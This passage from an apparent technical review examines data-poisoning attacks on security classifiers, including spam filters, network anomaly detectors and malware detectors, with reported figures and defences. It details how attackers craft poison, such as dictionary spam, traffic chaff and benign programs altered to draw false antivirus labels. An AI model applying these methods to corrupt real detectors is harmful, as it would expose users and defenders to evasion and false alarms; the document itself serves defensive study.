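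So the defender's threshold determines which error the same poison causes. An operator who tolerates an FPR of 5% gets false alarms, and one who insists on 1% gets an FNR of 100%. Newsome and colleagues also considered attackers who can get samples into either pool:

| What the attacker places | Learning method | Effect on the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Worms padded with useless strings, in the harmful pool | Conjunction | FNR rises, to as much as 100%, until enough samples arrive |
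| Worms with a few strings from a minority of ordinary traffic, in the harmful pool | Naive Bayes | FPR rises to that minority's share, or FNR reaches 100% |
| Harmless samples with all of those strings, in the harmful pool | Naive Bayes | The same choice, which is now easier to force |
| Samples with the worm's essential bytes, in the innocuous pool | Either | A signature that catches the worm seems to cause false positives; rejecting it raises FNR |
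| Samples with the useless strings, in the innocuous pool | Naive Bayes | The same choice as in row two, and easier for the attacker to plan |

Harmless samples in the harmful pool lower the score of real worms, by making the worm's essential bytes look less typical of worms, and raise the score of the ordinary traffic they resemble. Polygraph tried to prevent tampering with the innocuous pool by using traffic recorded before anyone could have known about the vulnerability. That keeps out the worm's essential bytes, but an attacker can plant the useless strings long before choosing a vulnerability.

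The evidence for the naive Bayes attacks is weaker than for the padding attacks, because Newsome and colleagues calculated when the naive Bayes attacks would succeed but did not try them on a running system.

### How SpamBayes came to block ordinary mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) ran their attack on a real product. SpamBayes, the filter described in section one, had over 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that the attacker could send messages that the filter would later train on, but that these would always be labeled "spam", which is a realistic limit because the messages are spam.

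SpamBayes starts by comparing how common a word *w* is in the two kinds of training mail:

*P*(*w*) = (share of spam containing *w*) / (share of spam containing *w* + share of legitimate mail containing *w*).

A word found only in spam gets 1 and a word found only in legitimate mail gets 0. To avoid trusting rare words too much, the filter pulls each score towards a prior guess *x*:

*f*(*w*) = (*s* × *x* + *N*(*w*) × *P*(*w*)) / (*s* + *N*(*w*)),

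where *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages containing the word and *s* is the weight of the guess. For a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. The result lies between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, "unsure" up to 0.9 and spam above that.

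The attack messages contain a huge number of ordinary words. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a fairly rare word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its *P*(*w*) is 0.05, which suggests a legitimate message. After 101 attack messages containing the word, 102 of 5,101 spam messages include it, and *P*(*w*) rises to 0.83. The same attack moves a more common word, found in 200 legitimate and 10 spam messages, only from 0.05 to 0.35. Because the scores move by different amounts, the attack also changes how messages rank, and a legitimate message full of rare words can score as more spam-like than some of the spam.

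Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on a spam filter trained on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam. Their most practical attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. That figure may include mail labeled "unsure", a label the researchers consider nearly as bad for the user, so at most 36% was labeled as spam. An attack using an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

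The false negative rate hardly changed. The attack can still help an ordinary spammer, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail to the filter will switch it off.

The 1% figure counts messages, and each attack message was enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attacker's mail contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or some 86% of the words in the training data. A contamination rate means little unless the tester says what unit it counts. An operator who limited the length of training messages would presumably weaken this attack.

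A narrower attack targets one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The researchers added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox and assumed that the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target. The filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets, but there were only 20, so the percentage is rough. Targeted poisoning of this kind would barely change a measured false positive rate.

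Resetting the thresholds did not fix the filter. Nelson and colleagues trained it on half of the data and chose new thresholds using the other half. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but even with only 1% attack messages it labelled almost all spam "unsure", which is close to missing it. Part of the cause may be that the half used to set the thresholds also contained attack messages. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of the change in the order of messages.

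### Adding noise to network traffic

A spam filter learns from two labelled classes, while an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and flags anything that differs enough from it. To evade an anomaly detector, an attacker has to widen the range of data it classifies as normal.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector of unusual traffic volumes on Abilene, a backbone network. The detector records the volume on every link at regular intervals and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which these readings vary most. On Abilene, four directions accounted for most of the variation. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and flags a reading if the squared size of the remainder exceeds a threshold. Its operator retrains it each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding the readings it flagged.

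The attacker in this study plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume, called chaff, along the route the flood will take. The chaff makes readings on that route vary more, which tilts one of PCA's "normal" directions towards the route. When the flood arrives, much of it counts as normal variation.

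In the team's preliminary experiments, the detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean traffic. Within a single training period, chaff that added an average of 4% to the volume on the affected links doubled the false negative rate to 8%, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% from week to week, the chance of getting a flood through reached 50% after three weeks. This "boiling frog" attack, as the researchers call it, needs less chaff but takes longer. Each retrained detector accepts slightly more than the last, so it rejects less of the following week's chaff.

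The attacker aims to raise the false negative rate (FNR), but the poisoning worsens the detector's whole tradeoff between misses and false alarms. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector did nearly as badly as one that flags readings at random, so moving the threshold could not have restored its performance.

ANTIDOTE, the team's robust variant, replaces the variance used in PCA with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Variance squares each deviation from the mean, so a few extreme readings dominate it. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the variance rises to about 1,254 and the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its threshold with a distribution that allows for more large deviations than the normal distribution, because the researchers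 had noticed such deviations in the data.

On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE's two error rates stayed close to those of the original detector. Rubinstein and colleagues report that on poisoned traffic it balanced the two rates far better than the original and protected nearly all routes through the network. I would expect it to perform somewhat worse against an attacker who knew the detector had changed, since the poisoning schemes in the study all work by inflating variance, the tactic ANTIDOTE was built to resist.

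### Capping the false-positive rate

Neither experiment shows how much poison would be too little to work. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) derived such a limit for a very simple detector. The detector averages recent inputs to get a centroid and flags any input further from it than a fixed radius. Each accepted input replaces an older one, so the centroid moves with the traffic. An attacker can move the centroid towards a planned exploit by sending inputs that lie just inside the radius on the exploit's side.

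An attacker who controlled all incoming traffic would succeed quickly. In tests with 250 training requests, replacing between 2% and 35% of them was enough. But if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the traffic, genuine inputs keep pulling the centroid back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. At a distance of *D* radii from its starting point, the attacker's average pull is proportional to ν and the opposing pull to (1 − ν) × *D*. The two balance at

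*D* = ν / (1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, there is a limit to how far the centroid moves on average. If the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, that limit is about 0.053 radii, and an exploit further than that outside the boundary stays detectable.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all genuine inputs. In practice, as the centroid moves, genuine inputs on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull it back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the FPR at α. If the detector flags more than this share of genuine inputs, it returns to a safe earlier state. The limit becomes

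*D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The cap works because an attacker can't make this detector miss an exploit without causing false positives along the way.

The researchers checked the limits on web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 real exploits. Depending on the exploit, the attacker needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A simulated attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16% for the hardest exploit, and failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6% for the easiest. Reaching such shares on a busy site would take a large number of requests, but on a site with 1,000 genuine requests a day, 15% of the traffic is only about 176 requests.

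To enforce the cap, the operator must know the FPR on genuine traffic, which the experiments estimated from a clean held-out set. If the operator could only count flags in the mixed traffic, the attacker's accepted inputs would dilute the rate. With 15% of the traffic under the attacker's control, a true FPR of 0.5% would look like 0.43%. An attacker might also trigger the cap deliberately to stop the detector from adapting to legitimate changes.

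The limits apply only to centroid detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University thesis, applies a similar approach to DBSCAN, LOF and the one-class support vector machine. It estimates the minimum number of crafted benign samples an attacker would need to make the detector accept an attack as normal.

### Six learning algorithms with flipped labels

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) compared six algorithms trained on four security data sets, which ranged from 1,367 to 692,703 records. They randomly flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the records, from harmful to benign or the reverse. This attack is cruder than those above and requires control over labels.

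Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, were affected most. With 15% of labels flipped in UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, a tree's accuracy fell by 15.04 percentage points and its FPR rose by 14.85. The study doesn't report the FNR, but its rise can be estimated from these two figures. The loss of accuracy is an average of the rises in FPR and FNR, weighted by the shares of benign and harmful inputs, so the FNR must also have risen by about 15 points for any reasonable mix of the two.

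Random mislabelling does not necessarily do this, because an ideal learner with unlimited data would still rank inputs correctly, as the previous section explained. But a decision tree has limited data and tends to memorise individual records, including the mislabelled ones. A random forest reduces the effect of these mistakes by averaging many trees. It was the most resilient of the six, losing 8.5 points of accuracy on the same data.

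The *k*-nearest-neighbours method shows the benefit of averaging more directly. It gives an input the majority label of the *k* most similar training records. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Data set | *k* = 3, clean | *k* = 3, 25% flipped | *k* = 15, clean | *k* = 15, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.5 | 69.3 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| CTU-13 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 96.6 | 87.5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6 | 64.5 | 80.7 | 74.6 |
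| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6 | 73.5 | 99.4 | 90.4 |

If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote of three neighbours is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote of fifteen is wrong under 2% of the time. Most of the measured losses are larger than that, so majority voting can't fully explain them, but a larger *k* clearly helps on all four datasets. Accuracy alone doesn't show which error rate rose.

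Poisoning seemed to weaken support vector machines and naive Bayes by raising their false positive rate (FPR). On CIC-IDS-2017, as poisoning rose from 20% to 25%, their accuracy fell by about 35 points and their FPR rose by 74, while the share of harmful inputs they caught went up, because they had started to flag nearly everything. These results call for caution because the study's tables of attack success list identical figures for the two algorithms on all four data sets, which looks like a copying error. Results for the perceptron, a simple neural network, varied too much to show a consistent pattern.

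Paracha and colleagues consider 10% to 15% poisoning the most dangerous range because the damage at 25% would be obvious, but an operator would need clean test data to see it. SpamBayes became unusable with 1% of its training messages poisoned, so resistance to random flips is weak evidence of resistance to samples an attacker designs.

In a doctoral thesis, Paracha (2026) tested a defence called SecureLearn against three poisoning attacks on classifiers with more than two classes. SecureLearn kept recall, the share of each class that a model correctly identifies, above 75%, and reduced the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, to 6%. For a detector with two classes, that recall would mean an FNR below 25%. The false discovery rate doesn't determine the FPR, which also depends on how many of the test inputs are harmful. At 75% recall and a 6% false discovery rate, the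 FPR would be about 4.8% if half of the inputs were harmful, and about 0.05% if one in a hundred were.

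## Malware detectors trained on altered benign programs

Companies that build malware detectors constantly need new files to train on. Many get them from VirusTotal, a website that scans any uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines. The engines' verdicts usually determine the file's label in the training data. An attacker can exploit this by uploading a harmless program that looks malicious to a learning algorithm but that the engines correctly clear, or a harmless program that the engines wrongly flag. Kozák and Jureček studied the first kind of poisoning in January 2025, and two other teams have since studied the second.

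### Benign programs that look malicious

Kozák and Jureček took seven published tools that alter a malicious Windows program until a classifier labels it benign. They reversed the goal, so that each tool altered a benign program until the classifier labeled it malicious. They ran one tool against two classifiers and the rest against one each, for a total of eight configurations. The benign programs came from a clean installation of Windows 10 and the malware from VirusShare, a public archive. One target classifier, MalConv, is a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input. The other uses gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) and takes 2,381 numbers that describe the file as input.

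The evasion rate is the share of altered files that the classifier gets wrong. It is a false negative rate (FNR) when the altered files are malware and a false positive rate (FPR) when they are benign programs.

| Tool (target classifier) | Altered benign programs flagged (%) | Altered malware missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AMG (GBDT) | 30.34 | 36.12 |
| ExtendDOS (MalConv) | 96.81 | 43.51 |
| FGSM (MalConv) | 30.96 | 42.16 |
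| FullDOS (MalConv) | 97.64 | 56.02 |
| GAMMA (MalConv) | 16.32 | 36.29 |
| MAB-Malware (GBDT) | 84.09 | 74.77 |
| MAB-Malware (MalConv) | 65.00 | 90.99 |
| PartialDOS (MalConv) | 71.88 | 93.05 |

Neither getting benign programs flagged nor getting malware missed is easier overall. The eight benign rates average 61.6% and the eight malware rates 59.1%, but weighting each altered file equally, instead of each tool, reverses the order, with 54.0% for benign programs and 57.2% for malware. The two rates can differ greatly for an individual tool. With ExtendDOS, MalConv missed 44% of the altered malware but flagged 97% of the altered benign programs, which a test on malware alone would not show.

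These rates leave out the classifiers' ordinary mistakes because the researchers discarded files that the tools had not changed, most of which the classifiers already got wrong. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) kept such files and reported an evasion rate of 98.35% for 44,347 altered malware files, but their classifier had detected only 42.1% of the source collection before anyone altered it. More than half of that 98.35% is therefore probably malware that the classifier would have missed anyway.

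A 97.64% evasion rate also doesn't mean that an attacker can get a company's software blocked, because the classifier flags the altered copy and its verdict on the company's own release doesn't change. To get the original program flagged, the attacker has to change the detector.

### Do benign examples make worse poison?

Kozák and Jureček next trained new GBDT detectors on data that included the altered programs. They replaced some ordinary benign files with altered benign programs and some ordinary malware with altered malware, so the labels stayed correct. They tested the detectors on 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files from EMBER, a public benchmark for Windows malware detection.

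Training on correctly labelled altered malware is adversarial training, so a careful defender might add some of this "poison" on purpose. The researchers didn't test the poisoned detectors on altered programs, so it is unclear whether they gained any robustness in exchange for what they lost.

In the first set of runs, each detector learned from 2,000 files and the poison came from a single tool. Without poison, the detection rate at an FPR of 1% was 62.44%. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, after 10% contamination.

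| Tool (target classifier) | Change with benign examples | Change with malware examples |
|---|---|---|
| AMG (GBDT) | +0.02 | −0.78 |
| ExtendDOS (MalConv) | +1.26 | −0.80 |
| FGSM (MalConv) | −1.95 | −2.60 |
| FullDOS (MalConv) | −2.86 | 0.00 |
| GAMMA (MalConv) | −1.52 | +1.40 |
| MAB-Malware (GBDT) | −0.57 | −2.05 |
| MAB-Malware (MalConv) | +0.49 | −0.94 |
| PartialDOS (MalConv) | −1.80 | −1.04 |

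On average, the detection rate fell by 0.87 points with benign examples and by 0.85 points with malware examples, a negligible difference. Four of the sixteen poisoned detectors did better than the unpoisoned one, by up to 1.4 points, and a fifth matched it exactly. Chance is the simplest explanation for this. Sampling 100,000 malicious test files gives a standard error of only about 0.15 points, so most of the variation probably comes from the choice of 2,000 training files. The paper mentions no repeated runs that would show how much this choice matters, so even the largest drop, 2.9 points with benign examples from FullDOS, could be due to chance.

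The unpoisoned detector was also weak. For comparison, Košťál and Jureček quote a detection rate above 98.2% at a false positive rate below 1% for the original EMBER model, and 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1% for its successor on a newer and harder collection. Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that having few benign programs limited the training set and made the effects of poisoning harder to compare. They conclude that when one tool is used at a time, benign and malware examples harm the detector about equally.

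Their claim that benign examples do more harm rests on a second experiment, which pooled the output of all the tools and used 30,000 training files. These are the detection rates after 10% contamination:

| FPR | Benign examples (%) | Malware examples (%) | Both kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.88 | 86.07 | 86.43 |
| 2% | 89.42 | 90.58 | 90.92 |
| 3% | 91.80 | 92.79 | 92.77 |
| 4% | 92.96 | 93.92 | 93.81 |
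| 5% | 93.41 | 94.81 | 94.67 |

The detector trained on benign examples performs worst in every row, but the rows show the same three detectors at five thresholds, so this is one comparison rather than five. The mixture in the last column does less damage than either kind of example alone at an FPR of 1% or 2%. This doesn't fit the claim very well, because if benign examples were more harmful than malware examples, the damage from a mixture should fall between the two.

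In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) trained a similar boosted-tree detector on about 33,000 Android apps and repeated the whole process ten times with different random splits. The standard deviation of the detection rate was 0.3 to 0.7 points at an FPR of 1%, and 4 to 8 points at 0.1%. A gap of 2.19 points between benign and malware examples would be hard to attribute to chance if the Windows results varied as little as the Android results did at 1%, but could easily be chance if they varied as much as at 0.1%. The Windows detectors had a much larger test set, which should make their rates steadier, but their detection rate climbs by more than four points between an FPR of 1% and 2%, so small shifts in the scores can change it substantially. Repeating the Windows runs would show whether the gap is due to chance.

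Even if the gap is repeatable, something other than the alterations might cause it. Each tool produced at most 3,158 altered benign programs, all from one Windows installation, while the malware examples came from a collection of at least 6,614 files. The pooled benign examples therefore include several versions of the same Windows components. Adding them replaces varied benign files with near-duplicates, which could lower detection even if the programs were unaltered. A run with the same Windows programs left unaltered would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

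Two more details weaken the claim:

- Six of the eight configurations aimed at MalConv, but the detector under test used GBDT. In both configurations that aimed at GBDT, altered malware was the more damaging poison.
- The size of the dose is uncertain. Kozák and Jureček define contamination as a share of the whole training set, yet in their runs 100% means that altered files replaced one whole class, or 15,000 of the 30,000 files. So 10% could be 1,500 files or 3,000.

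The claim is worth testing again, but these experiments don't establish it. They do suggest that altered files with correct labels are a fairly mild poison. Files with wrong labels seem to be much stronger. When Košťál and Jureček labelled altered malware as benign and added it to a training set, 0.5% contamination raised the share of altered malware that got past the retrained detector from 26.1% to 92.8%. (This is an error rate on altered files, so it isn't directly comparable with detection rates on ordinary ones.)

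### What a fixed false-positive rate leaves out

The evasion experiment by Kozák and Jureček measures false alarms directly. Their poisoning tables can't show an increase in false alarms, because each detector's threshold is set to give a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on clean test data. Any damage from poisoning can therefore appear only in the false negative rate (FNR).

An operator usually has no clean test set of 100,000 benign files for resetting the threshold, and may keep the old one after retraining. Take the invented detector used earlier, which has an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25% at its threshold of 2.33, and suppose that poisoned training data raise every score by 0.5. The inputs keep the same order, so a tester who resets the threshold will again report 75% detection at 1% FPR and conclude that the poisoning had no effect. An operator who keeps the threshold at 2.33 gets an FPR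 of 3.4% and an FNR of 12%. The scanner that examines 999,000 benign files would then raise about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

If the poison lowers every score by 0.5 instead, the operator's FPR falls to 0.24% and the FNR rises to 43%. The tester's figures again stay the same. Comparing detectors at a fixed FPR is a sound way to measure how well they rank files, but it doesn't give the error rates users would experience.

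### When antivirus engines supply the wrong label

Lan and colleagues developed AndroVenom, an attack that alters harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines label them as malware, even though the apps remain harmless. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 altered apps that the researchers uploaded, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each one. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding anything suspicious, and no engine flagged any of them. They then had the 160 apps deleted and simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating a database that other people use for training.

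The simulations gave a random share of the training apps false "malware" labels. They then set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of real malware, and measured the false positive rate (FPR). All three detectors in this table used the same description of each app, called Drebin, which lists features such as the permissions the app requests.

| Detector | FPR with no poison (%) | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
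|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Boosted trees | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Neural network | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 13.9 |

The researchers fixed the detection rate, so the damage appears as false alarms. The figures come from thresholds reset on clean data, and an operator using an old threshold could see different results. The damage is modest at 1% contamination, and an operator with a trusted test set would notice higher levels.

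The targeted version of the attack needs far less poison. The researchers targeted the TikTok app by adding five near-copies of it, falsely labeled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training data. They tested the three detectors above and two random forests that used other descriptions of the apps. At an FPR of 1%, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine TikTok app in all ten runs, and the neural network did so in eight. The boosted trees' detection rate on malware fell from 96.6% to 96.5%.

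A stricter threshold, set at an FPR of 0.1%, protected some detectors. The linear detector never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 false copies in its training data, but it missed about 43% of malware. The boosted trees flagged TikTok in none of the ten runs with five copies and in all ten with 500. The two random forests flagged it in eight or nine runs with five copies. The neural network flagged it in two to six runs, with no clear trend. Ten repetitions make these results fairly solid for this one app, but they don't show how often the attack would work on others.

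### Sixty targets and eight detectors

AndroVenom depends on knowing which parts of an app the detector ignores, and it gets programs mislabelled in only one direction. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on Windows detectors with neither restriction. It gets benign programs labelled as malicious and malware labelled as benign, and the attacker needs to know nothing about the detector that will learn from them.

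The researchers collected 241,070 Windows files, half of them malicious, and kept 20% for testing. To imitate VirusTotal, they ran 13 antivirus engines and labelled a file malicious if any engine flagged it. They trained eight detectors that represent programs in different ways, for example as raw bytes, sequences of instructions or images made from the file's contents. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that all the detectors had classified correctly. For each target, the researchers added 5 to 100 near-copies with false labels to the training data, retrained the detectors, and tested them on the unaltered target.

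| False copies per target | Share of training data per target | Malware targets missed (%) | Benign targets flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54.17 | 58.33 |
| 10 | 0.007% | 69.58 | 71.25 |
| 25 | 0.015% | 83.73 | 80.42 |
| 50 | 0.030% | 85.41 | 81.25 |
| 100 | 0.060% | 96.66 | 87.50 |

The last two columns are the FNR and FPR on the targets, averaged over the eight detectors. Both were zero before the attack.

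The contamination rate of 0.06% applies to each target. The researchers poisoned all 60 targets at once, so in the bottom row false copies made up 3.711% of the training data. They also tested whether one target's copies would work without the other 59 sets, using two well-known programs, the WannaCry ransomware and the main process of Kaspersky's antivirus scanner. With 100 copies of one target, all eight detectors got that target wrong. With five copies, four of the eight missed WannaCry and six flagged Kaspersky's program.

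The averages are steadier than the results for individual detectors. Success against MalConv2, a successor to MalConv, was 96.67% with 25 copies per target, 70.00% with 50 and 86.67% with 100. Extra poison shouldn't help the defender, so the dip probably reflects chance differences between training runs. The paper doesn't report repeated runs at each number of copies. The sample is also small, with thirty programs in each direction, and a different thirty could move the 87.50% figure by several points.

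All these figures assume that the attacker has already obtained the false labels. Targeting one engine at a time, the researchers got malware labelled benign in 90.96% of attempts on average. They report an average of 85.96% for getting benign programs labelled as malware, but this covers only the ten engines for which they found a working method. Counting the other three as failures would lower the average to 66%.

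Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered benign programs to VirusTotal, a harder test than 13 engines in a laboratory, and the average number of engines raising an alarm rose from 0 to 25.90. People who build training sets commonly treat a file as malicious once about ten engines flag it, so these programs would have entered the data with false labels. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.40 engines to 29.43, still far above ten, so those files would have kept their correct labels. Getting a chosen benign program flagged therefore looks practical today, while hiding malware this way has worked only in the 13-engine setting.

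The attack also requires the victim to collect the poisoned files. Yang and colleagues assume this happens but note that real companies may check where files came from, remove duplicates, scan again later or review files by hand. Based roughly on the table above, a company that removed 95 of every 100 false copies would reduce the attack's average success rate from 92.08% to 56.25%, which still leaves most targets misclassified.

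Six existing defences against poisoned data did less than that. The strongest still left a reported success rate of 82.14%, though the rates for the eight detectors average 82.9%, so the paper may contain a small error. Five of the six work by deleting the 5% of files in each class that look most suspicious. False copies made up less than 4% of the data, so these filters deleted enough files to remove them all, but most of the files they deleted were not false copies.

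### Why the overall rates hardly move

A company that retrained its detector on this poisoned data would probably see nothing wrong in its usual test results. Yang and colleagues measured overall performance by the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The eight unpoisoned detectors averaged 97.43%. The lowest average after poisoning was 97.28%, a loss of 0.15 points. Individual detectors lost up to about half a point in some settings and gained slightly in others. The spread the paper reports for each score measures variation between doses of poison, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary between identical runs.

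The loss is small because the test set contains about 24,100 benign files, and only 30 of them are targets. A detector with an FPR of 1% wrongly flags 241 benign files. If it also flags all 30 targets, the total rises to 271 and the FPR to 1.12%. Missing 30 malware targets raises the FNR by the same 0.12 points. For a detector with both error rates at 1%, the average success rates in the bottom row of the table would lower F1 by about 0.11 points.

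That case favors the defender, because the researchers drew the 60 targets from the test set. An ordinary company's test set may contain no targets, and one target among 24,100 benign files would raise the FPR by only 0.004 percentage points. Drawing a different 24,100 benign files would typically change a 1% FPR by about 0.06 points, fifteen times as much.

The FPR also weights every file equally, however many people use it. If a firm runs Kaspersky's scanner on 10,000 computers and the firm's malware detector starts to flag the scanner, the firm gets 10,000 alarms from what counts as one false positive in the test.

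The same gap exists for missed malware, as researchers have known for some time. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, hid a single malicious file by adding altered benign files with correct labels to the training data. This was a backdoor attack, so the malicious file needed a small harmless addition to match the altered files. Reducing its detection rate to zero took a large amount of poison, on average 8.7% of the training data for boosted trees and 7.5% for a neural network. Even so, overall test accuracy fell only from 97.87% to 97.12% for the trees and from 95.72% to 94.91% for the network. Hiding an entire malware family with a similar amount of poison lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, which a defender would notice.

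Shapira and colleagues proposed keeping a few samples of every malware family and comparing the detection rate for each family before and after retraining. This caught up to 99.23% of attacks on whole families. It failed against attacks on single files, because the detector still recognised the rest of the family. A vendor could make the same comparison for benign software by grouping programs by publisher, but it would have the same weakness. In a group of 100 programs, one poisoned target raises the group's false positive rate by only one percentage point, and only if that program is among those tested.

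## Filters that search training data for poison

Many defences against poisoning use data sanitisation, which means trying to delete the poisoned samples before training. The filter is a detector, and its positives are the samples it flags as poisoned. Its FPR is the share of clean samples that it discards, and its FNR is the share of poisoned samples that it keeps.

A higher FPR is acceptable in a filter than in a malware scanner, because nobody has to investigate a discarded training file. Suppose 100,000 samples include 60 poisoned ones, and a filter has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%. It deletes 54 poisoned samples and 4,997 clean ones. Only about 1% of what it deletes is poison, but the builder still has 95% of the clean data. The six remaining poisoned samples could be a bigger problem than the lost clean data, because in the Windows experiments of Yang and colleagues, five false copies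 of a program were enough to get it misclassified more than half of the time.

### How the filters work

The simplest filter represents each sample as a list of numbers, averages the samples in each class to find its centre, and discards any sample farther than a chosen radius from the centre of its class. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) defines this filter and another that measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres.

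When samples have many features, measuring distance from the centre along a single direction can reveal poison that total distance misses. Suppose there are 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean sample then lies about √512, or 22.6, from the centre. A sample that is average in 511 features and 22 standard deviations from the mean in the last lies only 22 from the centre, so a filter based on total distance keeps it.

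Spectral filters let the data pick the direction. They work on internal representations, which are the numbers that a neural network computes for a sample in one of its later layers:

1. Train a network on the unfiltered data.
2. Collect the representations of all samples in a class and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and discard the highest scores.

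If the poisoned samples have something in common that the clean ones lack, they cluster away from the clean samples and increase the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction and a share δ of the class is poison at distance *D*. The variance towards the poison is then 1 + δ(1 − δ)*D*². With *D* = 5, poison making up 5% of the class raises the variance to 2.19, but 0.5% raises it only to 1.12. In a class of 5,000 samples with 512 features, chance alone pushes the largest measured variance to about 1.74, so the filter would probably find the poison at 5% and miss it at 0.5%.

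*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) summarises several related methods. SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how the representations vary, which makes weak traces of poison easier to detect. Deep k-NN discards samples that lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours. Activation clustering splits a class into two groups and removes the smaller one. A separate check must first establish that the class contains poison, because the split produces a smaller group even in a clean class, and always removing that group could discard nearly half of the clean data.

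The remaining design is an ordinary classifier trained on clean and poisoned samples. It doesn't require a theory of what makes poison unusual, but someone has to provide poisoned samples for training.

### When the poison helps to define "normal"

A filter usually computes the centre, main direction of variation or set of neighbours it uses from the same data it is supposed to clean. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore distinguish fixed filters, whose rule the attacker can't influence, from filters that depend on the poisoned data.

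For the distance filter, it is easy to work out how much this dependence matters. Put the clean centre at 0 and let the attacker supply a share δ of the class, all at distance *d* in one direction. The measured centre moves to δ*d*, so the poison is only (1 − δ)*d* away from it and survives as long as *d* ≤ *r* / (1 − δ). The attacker can therefore shift the centre by at most

δ*r* / (1 − δ).

That is 3% of the radius if the attacker supplies 3% of the class, and 43% if the attacker supplies 30%. (The same ratio limited the attacker in Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector.)

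The radius is often an estimate too. Builders seldom know the right value, so they may discard a fixed share *q* of each class instead. If poison makes up a share *b* of the class and the filter catches a fraction *t* of it, then

FPR = (*q* − *bt*) / (1 − *b*).

When a filter deletes *q* = 5% of the training samples and *b* = 3% of the samples are poisoned, its false positive rate (FPR) is 2.1% if it catches all the poison and 5.2% if it catches none. The builder sees the same number of deletions in both cases. If *b* is 10%, a filter that deletes 5% of the samples leaves at least half of the poison in the data, however well it ranks the samples.

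In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022, first released in 2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that such filters can fail badly. They tested filters based on class centres and nearest neighbours. They also tested a filter that uses singular-value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the data, then discards samples that lie largely outside them, and another that discards samples poorly fitted by a model trained on the whole set. They estimated what was normal from the clean and poisoned data together, and had each filter remove 5% of each class.

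Adding 3% poison raised the test error on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email, from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The Enron figure doesn't show whether users would lose legitimate mail or receive more spam. Older attacks, which didn't account for the filters, failed. A builder who had tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked, as the designers of image detectors did before 2017.

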